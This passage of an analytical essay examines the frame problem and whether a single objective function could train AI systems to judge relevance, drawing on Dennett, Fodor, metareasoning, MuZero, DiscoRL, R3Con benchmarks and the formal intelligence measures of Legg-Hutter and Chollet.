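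The third robot may label everything correctly and still fail, because it has to examine each item before ignoring it. Dennett concludes that a robot needs to work with a small, well-chosen part of its knowledge, and to choose that part without examining everything it knows.

Better predictions alone wouldn't solve the frame problem. Dennett supposes that the second robot knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb stays on the wagon as it moves. The robot still has to find that number among all the others before the bomb explodes. The example is good support for the conjecture's assumption that judging relevance is a different ability from having knowledge.

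The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the problem even harder by arguing that anything could turn out to be relevant to anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the puzzle is how a mind could work out what to look up, not how it could retrieve it quickly. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after someone has chosen those two words. Fodor thought this was a fundamental barrier to explaining such thinking as computation.

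Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers these broader versions only superficially related to the original. This is a fair objection to the shared name, since the logics that solved the narrow problem don't help the third robot. But the conjecture depends on the broad problem, which Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines as explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to what matters in a given context.

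### Deciding what to decide with

Suppose the robot can either pull the wagon out or lift the battery off it. To compare the two, it needs a list of considerations. Choosing that list is a second decision, with parameters such as how long each item takes to check and how likely it is to change the plan. The robot has to estimate these, and choosing what evidence to use is a third decision. If every decision has to wait for a decision about how to make it, the robot never acts.

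Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, described a similar regress for contexts. Relevance depends on context. For example, a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard should attend to the cup if it is making tea, and to the newly exposed shelf if it is cleaning. But the robot can recognise the context only by picking out relevant features of the situation, and which features are relevant depends on a wider context.

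Both versions assume that deliberation settles every question of relevance. The regress ends at any level where a response happens without deliberation. For example, a person who hears a bang turns round without first deciding that bangs matter. Fodor replied that appealing to shortcuts like this doesn't explain how anyone draws the boundary between the information a shortcut uses and the information it ignores. Training is a possible answer, because trial and error can set the boundary in advance, and the trained system then doesn't have to justify it each time it acts. This is the best argument for involving an objective function at all.

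### Putting a price on thinking

Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), treat thinking as an action with costs and benefits. Reasoning about which reasoning to do is called metareasoning. In the simplest version, the value of a computation c is

VOC(c) = VOI(r) − cost(c)

where r is the result of the computation and VOI is the value of information. The result can be a conclusion that the system draws from facts it already has.

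Suppose pulling the wagon is worth 10 if nothing dangerous comes along with it and −100 if something does. Lifting the battery off is slower but safe, and worth 6. The robot estimates a 20% chance of danger, so pulling is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average, and without further thought the robot should lift. If it first works out what else is on the wagon, it can pull when that is safe and lift when it isn't, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. That is 3.2 more than lifting without checking, so if doing the computation takes 1 off the total, its net value is 2.2. A computation about wall colour with the same deduction has a net value of −1, because no answer would change the plan.

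The formula gives the right answer for both, but applying it also takes effort. If there are 1,000 possible computations and evaluating each one lowers the robot's payoff by 0.01, evaluating them all lowers it by 10, which is more than three times what the useful one gains. The robot would do better to lift the battery without thinking.

The exact calculation is much harder, because the value of one computation depends on what the robot might compute next. Ten computations, each done at most once, in any order and with the option of stopping at any point, allow 9,864,101 sequences, even before counting the different results each computation could give. Doing all ten would take far less computation than finding the best sequence. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) reports that most recent studies use greedy or approximate solutions, or keep to small problems because of computational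 limits, and it offers methods that can handle substantially larger ones.

Russell and Wefald approximate the value of each search step by treating it as the last before acting. They show that this assumption is untenable in general, and it fails for the lender's payment schedules from the first section. Learning either schedule alone is worth nothing, so if each costs 0.5 to look up, a lender who thinks one step ahead looks up neither. Looking up both would have been worth a net 3.5 − 1 = 2.5.

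But the approximation works well enough to be useful. Russell and Wefald used it in a program that plays the board game Othello. The program soundly beat one that used a standard search method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same evaluation function, so the advantage came from choosing which positions to examine. The regress stops at the formula because the program has no procedure for deciding whether the formula is worth using.

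This answers the regress but only partly answers Fodor, because the rules of Othello determine every move the program could examine. Nothing outside the board can matter, and the program never has to come up with a consideration that isn't already on its list.

### The claim that no algorithm can do it

Vervaeke's theory of relevance realization, which he published with two colleagues in 2012, is about how people manage without such a list. As Theologitis and colleagues summarise it, relevance depends on the task, but having a goal isn't enough to show people what is relevant. They find this out by interacting with their surroundings. What they learn changes what they attend to, which changes what they learn next. This process is called "enactive". For example, a detective doesn't rank every object in a house before starting, but may decide to search the garden after finding a muddy boot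 in the hall.

This is a plausible description of how people cope, but it doesn't specify a mechanism. Jaeger and colleagues think no algorithm could fully capture the process. An algorithm needs a well-defined problem, and in their view relevance realization is what turns an ill-defined situation into one.

Language models are an obvious test of whether relevance can be computed. McCarthy, whom Dennett quotes, describes someone who hears the puzzle about getting missionaries and cannibals across a river in a small boat. This person suggests walking to a bridge upstream and, when told there isn't one, using a helicopter. Nothing in the puzzle rules these out, and no finite list of exclusions could cover every such suggestion. A language model will normally just start planning boat trips. It will also answer a question about dinner without discussing the colour of the kitchen walls, although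 no one gave it a list of things to leave out.

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models sidestep the frame problem. A 500-word reply from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms, far too many to compare. A language model instead builds its reply by repeatedly predicting a plausible next word and adding it. A mechanism called attention weights each earlier word by how much it should influence the prediction, and training adjusts how the network computes those weights to improve its predictions.

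Attention doesn't quite meet Dennett's demand, though, because the model still examines all the text it is given. In its standard form, attention compares each word with every earlier one, which makes about half a million pairs in a 1,000-word text. But each comparison takes little computation, and the hardware does many at once. Dennett's third robot failed because it labelled thousands of implications slowly, and it might have got the battery out if it had been fast enough. The model comes closer to what Dennett wanted in how it uses what it learned in training, which it doesn't search item by item.

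Language models are strong evidence against the claim that no algorithm can handle ordinary, open-ended relevance. They are hardly evidence against the weaker claim that no algorithm can handle it completely, and it is unclear what would be, since people don't handle it completely either. A defender could also argue that the models borrow their sense of relevance, because their training text comes from people who had already decided what was worth mentioning. That is a good point about where the ability comes from, but it doesn't show that the resulting algorithm lacks the ability, and the conjecture requires only a system that works.

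### Values as filters

Heylighen also suggests why relevance and values go together. An animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. The taste is both a prediction that the berry will cause illness and a valuation of it as bad. Evolution produced many such mechanisms, which direct perception towards food and danger and away from neutral background, so values work as relevance filters. This fits the lender example, in which the missed bill mattered at one cost of default and not at another.

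Heylighen then argues that any realistic utility function is physically uncomputable, because too many variables interact for any computer to evaluate every outcome. This rules out checking every possibility and picking the best. Premise 3 depends on training on a score, which doesn't require computing the score's maximum. By Heylighen's own figures, a chess player would have to consider about 4 × 10^88 sequences of moves to check every possibility, yet programs learn to play chess very well from the results of a limited number of games.

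He is more persuasive when he argues that no one could write down the whole score. Even a shopper with 24 criteria for a purchase has no precise way to measure elegance or weigh it against safety, and people are unaware of many of the values they use. Language models pick up some of these values from text without anyone listing them. This helps with everyday relevance, but it bypasses premise 3 rather than satisfying it, because the objective is still to predict the next word.

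### What current models miss

A model that handles a conversation well may still fail with a large collection of documents. *Realize What Matters*, whose results on *Dracula* came up in the first section, presents R3Con, a system based on Vervaeke's theory, and compares it with nine existing methods for handling such collections. Six of the nine first turn the documents into summaries, graphs or tables. The other three are agents that search the documents or write code to explore them. Nearly all the systems ran on the same 35-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5, so the comparison is mostly between methods of selection.

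The systems failed on *Dracula* in different ways. One summarised the documents before it had the question, so it discarded the names of the crewmen who died on the ship. Another had the question but couldn't reinterpret earlier documents in the light of later ones, so it dropped the clue in the ship's log that identifies the corpse. A third kept running notes as it read, but they no longer included the deaths by the time it reached the evidence that Dracula was aboard.

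These are mostly cases of losing relevant information, but Theologitis and colleagues also guarded against models being misled by irrelevant information. When R3Con rereads a document, the model doesn't see its own earlier summary of it, because an incomplete first impression might distract it.

They tested R3Con on two benchmarks. CorpusQA's questions each draw on hundreds of documents, and Loong sorts its questions by the kind of reasoning they need. Another language model marked the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for R3Con and the best rival in each field.

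| Benchmark and field | R3Con | Best rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorpusQA, finance | 82.42 | 55.42 | 27.00 |
| CorpusQA, education | 75.61 | 53.66 | 21.95 |
| CorpusQA, real estate | 41.25 | 38.27 | 2.98 |
| Loong, finance | 50.59 | 41.67 | 8.92 |
| Loong, academic papers | 27.58 | 19.70 | 7.88 |
| Loong, law | 24.29 | 24.26 | 0.03 |

To find out which part of the system mattered, the team removed one part at a time. Without the stage that extracts relevant material, overall accuracy fell from 70.64% to 52.58% on CorpusQA and from 37.43% to 23.96% on Loong. Removing the tables and other structures lowered accuracy less, by 7.42 and 4.46 points respectively. So selecting relevant material contributed most of the improvement, although the extraction stage also gives the model extra passes over the text, which might help for other reasons.

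The part of the method closest to Vervaeke's theory may matter least. Rereading lets later discoveries change what earlier documents mean, but the team reports that using fewer rounds loses little accuracy. With only one round, the model summarises each document without seeing the other summaries. The second reading explains how R3Con solved the *Dracula* task, but most of the gain on the benchmarks seems to come from the simpler step of asking what each document contributes to the question.

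Even with this help, the model was unreliable. On Loong, R3Con correctly answered 66% of the questions that required locating a single piece of evidence, 34% of those that required a chain of reasoning, and 23% of those that required sorting evidence into groups. Some of the errors may come from bad arithmetic or logic rather than bad selection. The model is also fairly small. On CorpusQA, R3Con scored 71%, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 70% with the larger Claude Sonnet 5 and no special method. R3Con's run cost $439 and Claude Code's cost $1,625. The similar scores suggest that a stronger general model can make up for much of what a weaker one gains from explicit selection.

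R3Con also avoids the hardest part of the frame problem by reading every document. Its summaries add up to about 1% of the original text, so they fit easily into the model's input. But Theologitis and colleagues acknowledge that a system searching something as large as the open web would need to direct its attention more selectively. At that scale, it has to ignore most documents without opening them, which is what Dennett asked for.

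### One skill, and one objective?

Premise 2 looks more plausible now that language models exist. A single network, using the same attention mechanism throughout, judges relevance fairly well in recipes, contracts and computer code, which Fodor would have had trouble explaining.

But one mechanism can contain many skills. R3Con applies the same procedure to every field, yet it gained 27 points over the best competing method on financial questions and nothing on legal ones. If poor judgment of relevance were a single fault that held models back everywhere, fixing it should have helped more evenly. The legal questions may be hard for some unrelated reason, but then better judgment of relevance alone wouldn't bring general competence, which is a problem for premise 5.

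Theories of the mind also tend to describe many mechanisms rather than one. Heylighen describes many partly independent mechanisms of valuation, which compete and negotiate but never reduce to one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proposal by Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars in which many specialist processes work in parallel and no central one determines relevance. Latapie's *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) argues that AI lacks a single ingredient, but then divides common sense into contextual learning, adaptive reasoning, embodied cognition and starting with minimal prior knowledge, which makes it harder to supply in one step than the title implies.

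Premise 3 doesn't require relevance to be a single skill, because one objective could train a whole collection of relevance skills. Natural selection favors organisms roughly by how many descendants they leave, and that crude criterion produced taste, pain, curiosity and fear. However, next-word prediction already trains some relevance skills. Nobody designed it as an objective for relevance, but a network that attends to the wrong words predicts badly, so training on prediction also improves relevance. If an indirect objective already provides much of the benefit, a direct one has less to add, and a sudden jump is less likely.

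Theologitis and colleagues suggest that developers could use their principles to produce training examples that teach models to organise large amounts of material themselves. This is close to an objective for choosing decision parameters. But developers would need questions with known answers to score the result, and whoever wrote those questions would already have decided what the model should treat as relevant.

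## Game-playing systems that learned what to represent

A program learning a game doesn't need questions with known answers, because the rules determine who won. It can practise millions of times and get a score each time, without anyone telling it which features of a position matter. MuZero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in 2019 and published in *Nature* in 2020, used such scores to learn its own internal model of each game. It is probably the closest anyone has come to building the conjecture's mechanism.

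MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, also taught itself to play, but it was given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) explains that when AlphaZero looked ahead, it used the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero uses a learned model for all three. It can still check which moves are legal in the current position, but not in the positions it considers when looking ahead.

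### Predicting only what a player needs

In an Atari game, MuZero receives the last 32 screens and the last 32 actions. Each screen has 96 × 96 pixels in three colours, so the screens alone contain about 885,000 numbers. MuZero then chooses an action in four steps.

1. A representation function turns the screens and actions into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers with no fixed meaning.
2. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
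3. A prediction function takes a hidden state and estimates its value (the total reward still to come, with later rewards counting for slightly less) and a policy (a probability for each next action).
4. A search uses these functions to try out many sequences of imagined actions, concentrating on the promising ones. MuZero tends to play the action that the search explored most often.

To train the three functions, MuZero takes a stretch of a past game, runs its model forward through the actions it actually played, and compares the predictions with what happened. The loss, which training tries to lower, is

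loss = Σ_{k=0}^{K} [l^r(u_k, r_k) + l^v(z_k, v_k) + l^p(π_k, p_k)] + c‖θ‖²

Here r_k, v_k and p_k are the predicted reward, value and policy after k steps, and K is 5. The target u_k is the actual reward from the game. The target z_k is the final result in a board game, or in Atari the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of the rest. The target π_k is the policy the search produced. Each l measures the size of an error, and the last term discourages large values of θ, the adjustable numbers in the networks.

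No term in MuZero's loss compares the hidden state with the screen. A bullet that covers four pixels makes up about 0.04% of the picture, so a model trained to redraw the screen could leave it out with almost no increase in error. If the bullet is about to end the game, a model trained to predict the score has to represent it. MuZero can also leave out a changing background that covers half the screen but doesn't affect the score.

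This differs slightly from relevance in the lender example. When a default costs 5, knowing about the missed bill is worth nothing to the lender, but a system that predicts value would still keep that information because the two groups bring in different amounts. MuZero keeps whatever affects the score, even if it doesn't affect the choice.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and slightly exceeded it at Go, with less computation per position. At Go, its learned model performed as well as AlphaZero's perfect simulator even when both searched for 10 seconds a move, about 100 times as long as in training. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested MuZero on 57 Atari games, with scores scaled so that 100% equals a human tester's score.

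| System | Frames of play per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 (previous record) | 37.5 billion | 1,920.6% | 4,024.9% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041.1% | 4,999.2% |
| LASER (previous record with little data) | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731.1% | 2,168.9% |

To see what the training method contributed, the team kept the network the same size but replaced MuZero's objective with the one R2D2 used. On Ms. Pac-Man, the altered system learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. It also did no search, so the difference can't be attributed to the objective alone. The team guesses that search gave MuZero better targets to learn from.

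### When one model can stand in for another

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a model can leave out so much. Planning methods repeatedly update their estimate of how good a state is:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

This update is the expected reward for the next action under policy π, plus the value v of the next state s′, discounted by γ. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions therefore computes the same updates with either model.

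For example, suppose a van that takes a bridge is equally likely to find a clear road, worth 10 to the driver, or a traffic jam, worth 0. A simpler model predicts that the van will always find a slow road worth 5. This matches the true average, so the simpler model is good enough for valuing the bridge. But if the driver has to catch a ferry and only the clear road is fast enough, the true chance of catching it is 50%, while the simpler model predicts zero because it leaves out the variation in traffic, which didn't matter for the first goal.

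Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and value functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, until only the perfectly accurate one is left. In a world with 10 states, 4 actions and known rewards, a model of how actions change the state has 360 free numbers. With four suitably different policies and five independent value functions, their bound leaves at most 200 of them free. With ten independent value functions, none are free, and the model has to match the effects of every action in every state.

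This is a difficulty for premise 4, that the skill works in every domain. A representation is efficient because it omits information, but a system that must serve every possible goal can't omit any. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), describes the principle as a way to learn models that leave out whatever is unrelated to the task of interest, so someone has to choose the task first.

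The theory also gives the conjecture some support. Nobody needs a system that serves every possible goal, and Grimm and colleagues prove that a model which is right for two value functions is also right for any weighted sum of them. In the first section's example of choosing a flat, a model that correctly predicts both rent and travel time would suit a tenant who values an hour at 5 and one who values it at 10. It wouldn't suit a tenant who cares about noise from the nightclub, because no weighted sum of rent and travel time predicts noise. A good representation can therefore remain useful when the weights change, but may need to be replaced when a new variable matters.

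### Sixty games and sixty separate players

MuZero learned three board games and 57 Atari games, each one separately, so the network that plays chess can't play Go. The games share only the training procedure, which people wrote. MuZero therefore never had to use what it had learned about what matters in one game to play another.

Learning each Atari game also took 20 billion frames of practice, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The version that used less data still needed about 39 days per game. Most decisions outside games have no reliable score, and people can't repeat them for ten years to find out which considerations matter.

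Even within one game, MuZero learns a fairly narrow model. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained agents on Breakout and two simpler control tasks, then used each agent's model to predict how much reward various policies would earn. The models were generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies well, and they got worse as the policy differed more from the one that had collected the training data. MuZero still works because its search favours actions to which its policy network already gives high probability, and the model is more accurate for those.

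The van's driver had a similar problem, though the cause may differ. MuZero's model might have discarded information that other policies need, or it might have been trained on too few examples of unusual play. Either way, the model is unreliable for a new way of playing. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) cites earlier evidence that MuZero doesn't always generalise perfectly on its own, even though it has several features that researchers expected to help.

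Some people have nevertheless seen AlphaZero as a sudden advance in generality, since one system learned several games. AI Impacts discusses this claim but says it hasn't investigated it. It mainly doubts whether anyone had put much effort into playing many games with one system. If nobody had, we would learn little from a jump on that measure. A single jump among many areas of AI research also wouldn't make another much more likely. AI Impacts would expect more discontinuities around AGI if recent AI progress included at least one substantial jump on a measure people had already been trying to improve.

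Atari scores are such a measure, and MuZero's gains there look modest. Its median score was about 6% higher than the previous record and its mean about 24% higher. With little data, its median was 70% higher, a bigger advance but still at the same games.

AI Impacts also reports a suggestion that the mental moves needed for Go might be nearly all that many intellectual tasks require, given some way to navigate a large number of contexts. The conjectured objective function could provide that way, since a system that knew what mattered in each context could apply the same planning in all of them. MuZero shows that planning and representation can work well together, but it must be trained from scratch for each new context.

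### A machine-made rule for learning

MuZero's designers decided that it should predict reward, value and policy. DiscoRL, another DeepMind system, automated part of that decision by discovering rules for training other agents (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025).

Each agent in DiscoRL has a policy and some standard predictions, but it also makes predictions with no assigned meaning. A separate neural network, the meta-network, reads the agent's recent outputs and rewards and produces targets for the policy and predictions, which the agent then adjusts towards those targets. At first the meta-network is random, so its targets are useless. DiscoRL trains many agents with it, estimates how small changes to the meta-network would have affected their rewards, and makes the changes that would have increased them. Repeating this many times turns the meta-network into a learning algorithm.

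This is closer to premise 3 than MuZero is, because the training affects what agents learn to predict as well as how they act. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the team's *Nature* article, reports that the new predictions often spike before important events such as large rewards, and that they depend on different parts of the screen than the policy and value predictions do. So the agents were tracking useful information that nobody had specified.

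According to the summary, the team discovered a rule called Disco57 on the 57 Atari games, where it scored 13.86 on a normalised measure that averages the middle half of the results. This beat every published human-designed rule, though Disco57 was developed on those same games. It also beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of games it had never encountered, with randomly generated levels. It was competitive at the survival game Crafter and reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in NetHack, a complicated dungeon game.

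A second rule, Disco103, came from a wider set of 103 environments, which added ProcGen and a collection of three-dimensional tasks. It performed about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other benchmarks. It reached human level at Crafter and came close to MuZero's results at the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, neither of which was used to discover it.

This is good evidence that a way of learning can transfer. But a new agent trained with Disco103 still starts NetHack knowing nothing about the game, and has to learn from its own play. The conjecture requires a system that can enter a new field and soon work out what matters there. A better way of learning would shorten that process by an unknown amount.

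The history also looks gradual. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had already discovered a complete learning rule in toy environments, and it achieved what they called non-trivial performance on Atari. The record-breaking version came five years later. Christiano's argument predicts roughly this pattern, in which a mediocre version comes before a good one. Disco103 used almost twice as much computation as Disco57 (about 123,000 chip-core hours, up from 66,000) and 46 more environments, and it improved broadly without a sudden change in kind.

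### Testing the rule outside its home

Researchers have since tested Disco103 in settings that its designers didn't choose. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) examined the memory that the rule builds up while it trains an agent. In Catch, a simple game of catching a falling ball, Luo multiplied every reward by the same factor. Disco103 worked with factors from 0.001 to 1,000, but only from 1 to 1,000 when Luo kept resetting its memory to zero. The rule had apparently learned to use this memory to adjust to the size of the rewards, which is a useful and fairly general skill.

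Another of Luo's tests reversed the controls partway through training, which made much of what the agent had learned misleading. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, a well-known human-designed algorithm, with an advantage of 0.516 on Luo's measure. But DQN's store of past experience was a different size from Disco103's. DQN led by 0.090 when the stores had equal capacity, and by 0.315 when the store was cleared as the controls reversed. Much of the apparent skill at adapting came from how much old experience each system kept, which a person had chosen.

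Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, asked whether discovery needs human-designed games. Gaspard built games from random neural networks, which determined how each action changed the game and what reward it brought. Gaspard trained the new rule on 16 of these games, then compared it with other rules on six human-designed tasks. The table gives average final scores (higher is better).

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
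|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN improved on the untrained rule everywhere, so it learned something in random worlds that carried over to real games, but it scored below DQN on all six of these tasks. On four unseen random games, it closed an average of 96% of the gap between random play and DQN and beat DQN on one, so it transferred much better to games of the same kind. Gaspard used about 150 times less experience than it took to discover Disco57, and can't tell whether GREMLIN needed more training or more varied games.

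Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six tasks. The agents in this test were small, trained briefly and read the Atari machine's memory instead of its screen, so the result doesn't contradict DeepMind's. But it suggests that the rule's advantage depends on conditions like those in which it developed.

Results on cooperation were also mixed. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used Disco103 to train agents alongside partners that were also learning. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.066, but the agent trained with Disco103 got slightly worse when paired with its original, untrained partner. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for agents trained with a standard method.

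### What people still chose

Each of these systems automated something people had previously supplied, but people still made several of the choices that determine what counts as relevant.

| System | What it learned | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Which moves are promising and who is likely to win | The rules, the board as input and the score |
| MuZero | The same, plus an internal model of the game | The inputs, the score and the decision to predict reward, value and policy |
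| DiscoRL | How agents should learn, and some of what they should predict | The environments and their scores, the agents' design and the form of the learning rule |
| GREMLIN | How agents should learn | The recipe for random games, the reward formula and the test for selecting games |

MuZero's inputs show how much can depend on such a choice. Its designers gave it the last 8 positions in Go and shogi but the last 100 in chess, so that it could predict draws correctly. A chess game can end in a draw because too many moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move, and the pieces on the board don't show how many have passed. Training on the current position alone could not have supplied that information, so the designers had to add it to the input, just as somebody had to add a column to the tenant's spreadsheet.

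DiscoRL has a similar limit at a higher level. In a commentary in *Nature*, Lehman (2025) points out that its designers defined the space of possible learning rules, making it wide enough to contain new ideas but narrow and smooth enough to search. Very different kinds of reinforcement learning fall outside that space, and including them would take new human insight. DiscoRL also improves its rule through a long series of small changes, which Lehman thinks is unlikely to produce unlimited innovation. He considers language models that write code a more obvious way to explore new algorithms.

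A defender of the conjecture could call all this unfinished engineering, since each system in the table automated something its predecessor left to people. That is fair for the inputs, the models and the learning rules. The score is harder to automate, because every system needs it to judge whether any other change was an improvement. Lehman calls designing robust rewards for complex real-world tasks an unsolved problem that current meta-learning methods can't address.

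## Formal measures of intelligence and the ARC tests

MuZero and similar systems each learned from the score of a particular game. A score for intelligence itself would remove the need for a separate score in each domain, so it would be the natural candidate for the conjecture's objective function. Researchers have defined at least two such scores.

### A sum over every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is

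Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ^π

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, returns an observation and a reward after each action. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V_μ^π is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The agent's score, Υ, is a weighted sum of its expected total rewards in all the environments in E, with more weight on simpler ones.

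Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with 20 bits. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

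The measure ranks some familiar systems sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which action brought reward after each observation does better, because it gains a little reward in almost every environment.

Nobody can compute the score exactly. Finding K requires showing that no shorter program produces the same output, but some shorter programs run forever and no general method can identify them all. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", so more computation can improve an estimate without ever determining the exact value. Legg and Hutter suggest generating random programs and testing the agent on a finite sample of them. Gaspard's random games were a small experiment of roughly this kind, and what the learning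 rule learned from them helped only modestly in games that people had designed.

The score also depends on the choice of programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess is a very simple environment. Suppose one agent earns rewards only in environment X and another earns the same rewards only in Y. If X takes 12 bits to describe and Y takes 20, the first agent scores 256 times as high. In a language where those lengths are swapped, the second agent scores 256 times as high. Switching from one language to another changes the complexity of any environment by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of even 30 bits alters an environment's weight by a factor of about a billion.

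Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent agents, though they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that, for any choice of weights, the highest-scoring agent is the one that maximises expected reward under those weights. Each choice therefore has its own ideal agent, and the formula can't determine which choice is right. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

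A bigger problem for the conjecture is that an agent with a perfect score wouldn't need to choose what to consider. Legg and Hutter call this theoretical agent AIXI. It has unlimited computing power, so it can weigh every environment that fits its experience and every possible future. Unlike Dennett's robots, which had to deal with a bomb before it went off, AIXI never has to ignore anything to save time.

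Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing resources out of the definition. They argue that we wouldn't call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Real machines have limited resources, so one with a high score would still have to be selective. But this selectivity would be a by-product of earning rewards, as it was in MuZero.

The weights don't favour that skill either. They depend on the complexity of the whole environment, including parts that have no effect on the reward. If two rooms pose the same problem but one has elaborate scenery that adds 20 bits to its description, success in that room counts about a millionth as much as success in the other. There are many more possible rooms with scenery than bare ones, so together they may still matter, but an agent gets no special credit for ignoring the scenery.

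### Learning a lot from a little

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to judging a system by its skill, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified notation, his formula is

I = Avg_{T∈scope} [ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C P_C · GD / (P + E)]

T is a task, and the scope is the set of tasks under consideration. For each task, someone sets a sufficient level of skill, θ_T, and decides how much it is worth to reach that level, ω_T. C is a curriculum, or sequence of training experiences, that gets the system to that level, and P_C is its probability. The remaining three terms compare lengths of programs:

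- GD, generalization difficulty, is the share of the shortest good solution that is still missing after you take into account the system's starting state and the shortest program that would have been perfect in training.
- P, priors, is the share of that solution that the system's starting state already provides.
- E, experience, is the amount of relevant and new information the system receives in training, divided by the length of the solution.

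Three invented learners show how this works. All of them always reach the required skill at a task, but they get there differently.

| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Program with the solution built in | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slow learner's experience exceeds 1 because it must see some information more than once, and each viewing counts until it has learned the information. The third program gets no credit for a skill that its programmer built in.

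Chollet's measure comes much closer than Legg and Hutter's to directly scoring how well a learner chooses what matters. If a learner reads ten pages of noise with one useful line, only that line counts as experience. A learner that overlooks the line and needs to see it again gets a lower score. But calculating the score requires the shortest program that solves the task. Finding that program is impossible in general, for the same reason that Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, and it would mean having the solution before scoring the learner.

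Chollet also gives a reason to keep information that looks irrelevant. Suppose a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". This rule fails if the next point is −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A system that kept both old points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. The points' exact positions weren't needed to describe the first two examples, but they helped with the third. An objective that trained a system to discard whatever hadn't mattered so far could therefore make it less general.

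His paper makes a claim very close to premise 3. He writes that developers could treat creating an intelligent system as an optimisation problem, with a computable approximation of his formula as the objective function. He doesn't supply the approximation. He expects one for generalization difficulty to become available as people make progress on programs that solve his own test. But the conjecture requires the objective to come first and produce the capable system.

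Someone also has to choose the scope and the value of each task, and Chollet accepts that these choices are subjective. He thinks it makes no sense to aim for absolute general intelligence. Even human generality has a limited scope, since people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points but do worse at finding the longest than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet therefore treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, which leaves room for a fast rise but makes it less likely that a single ingredient is missing.

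### Agents that make their own objectives

Both formulas score how well an agent pursues goals that come from outside it. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, suspects that the search for one ultimate objective is misguided, and that an important part of human intelligence is the ability to make new objectives. He proposes giving agents a "subjective function", a way of scoring possible goals that depends on the agent's own state. His main example is expected prediction error:

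U_g = V_g − V̂_g

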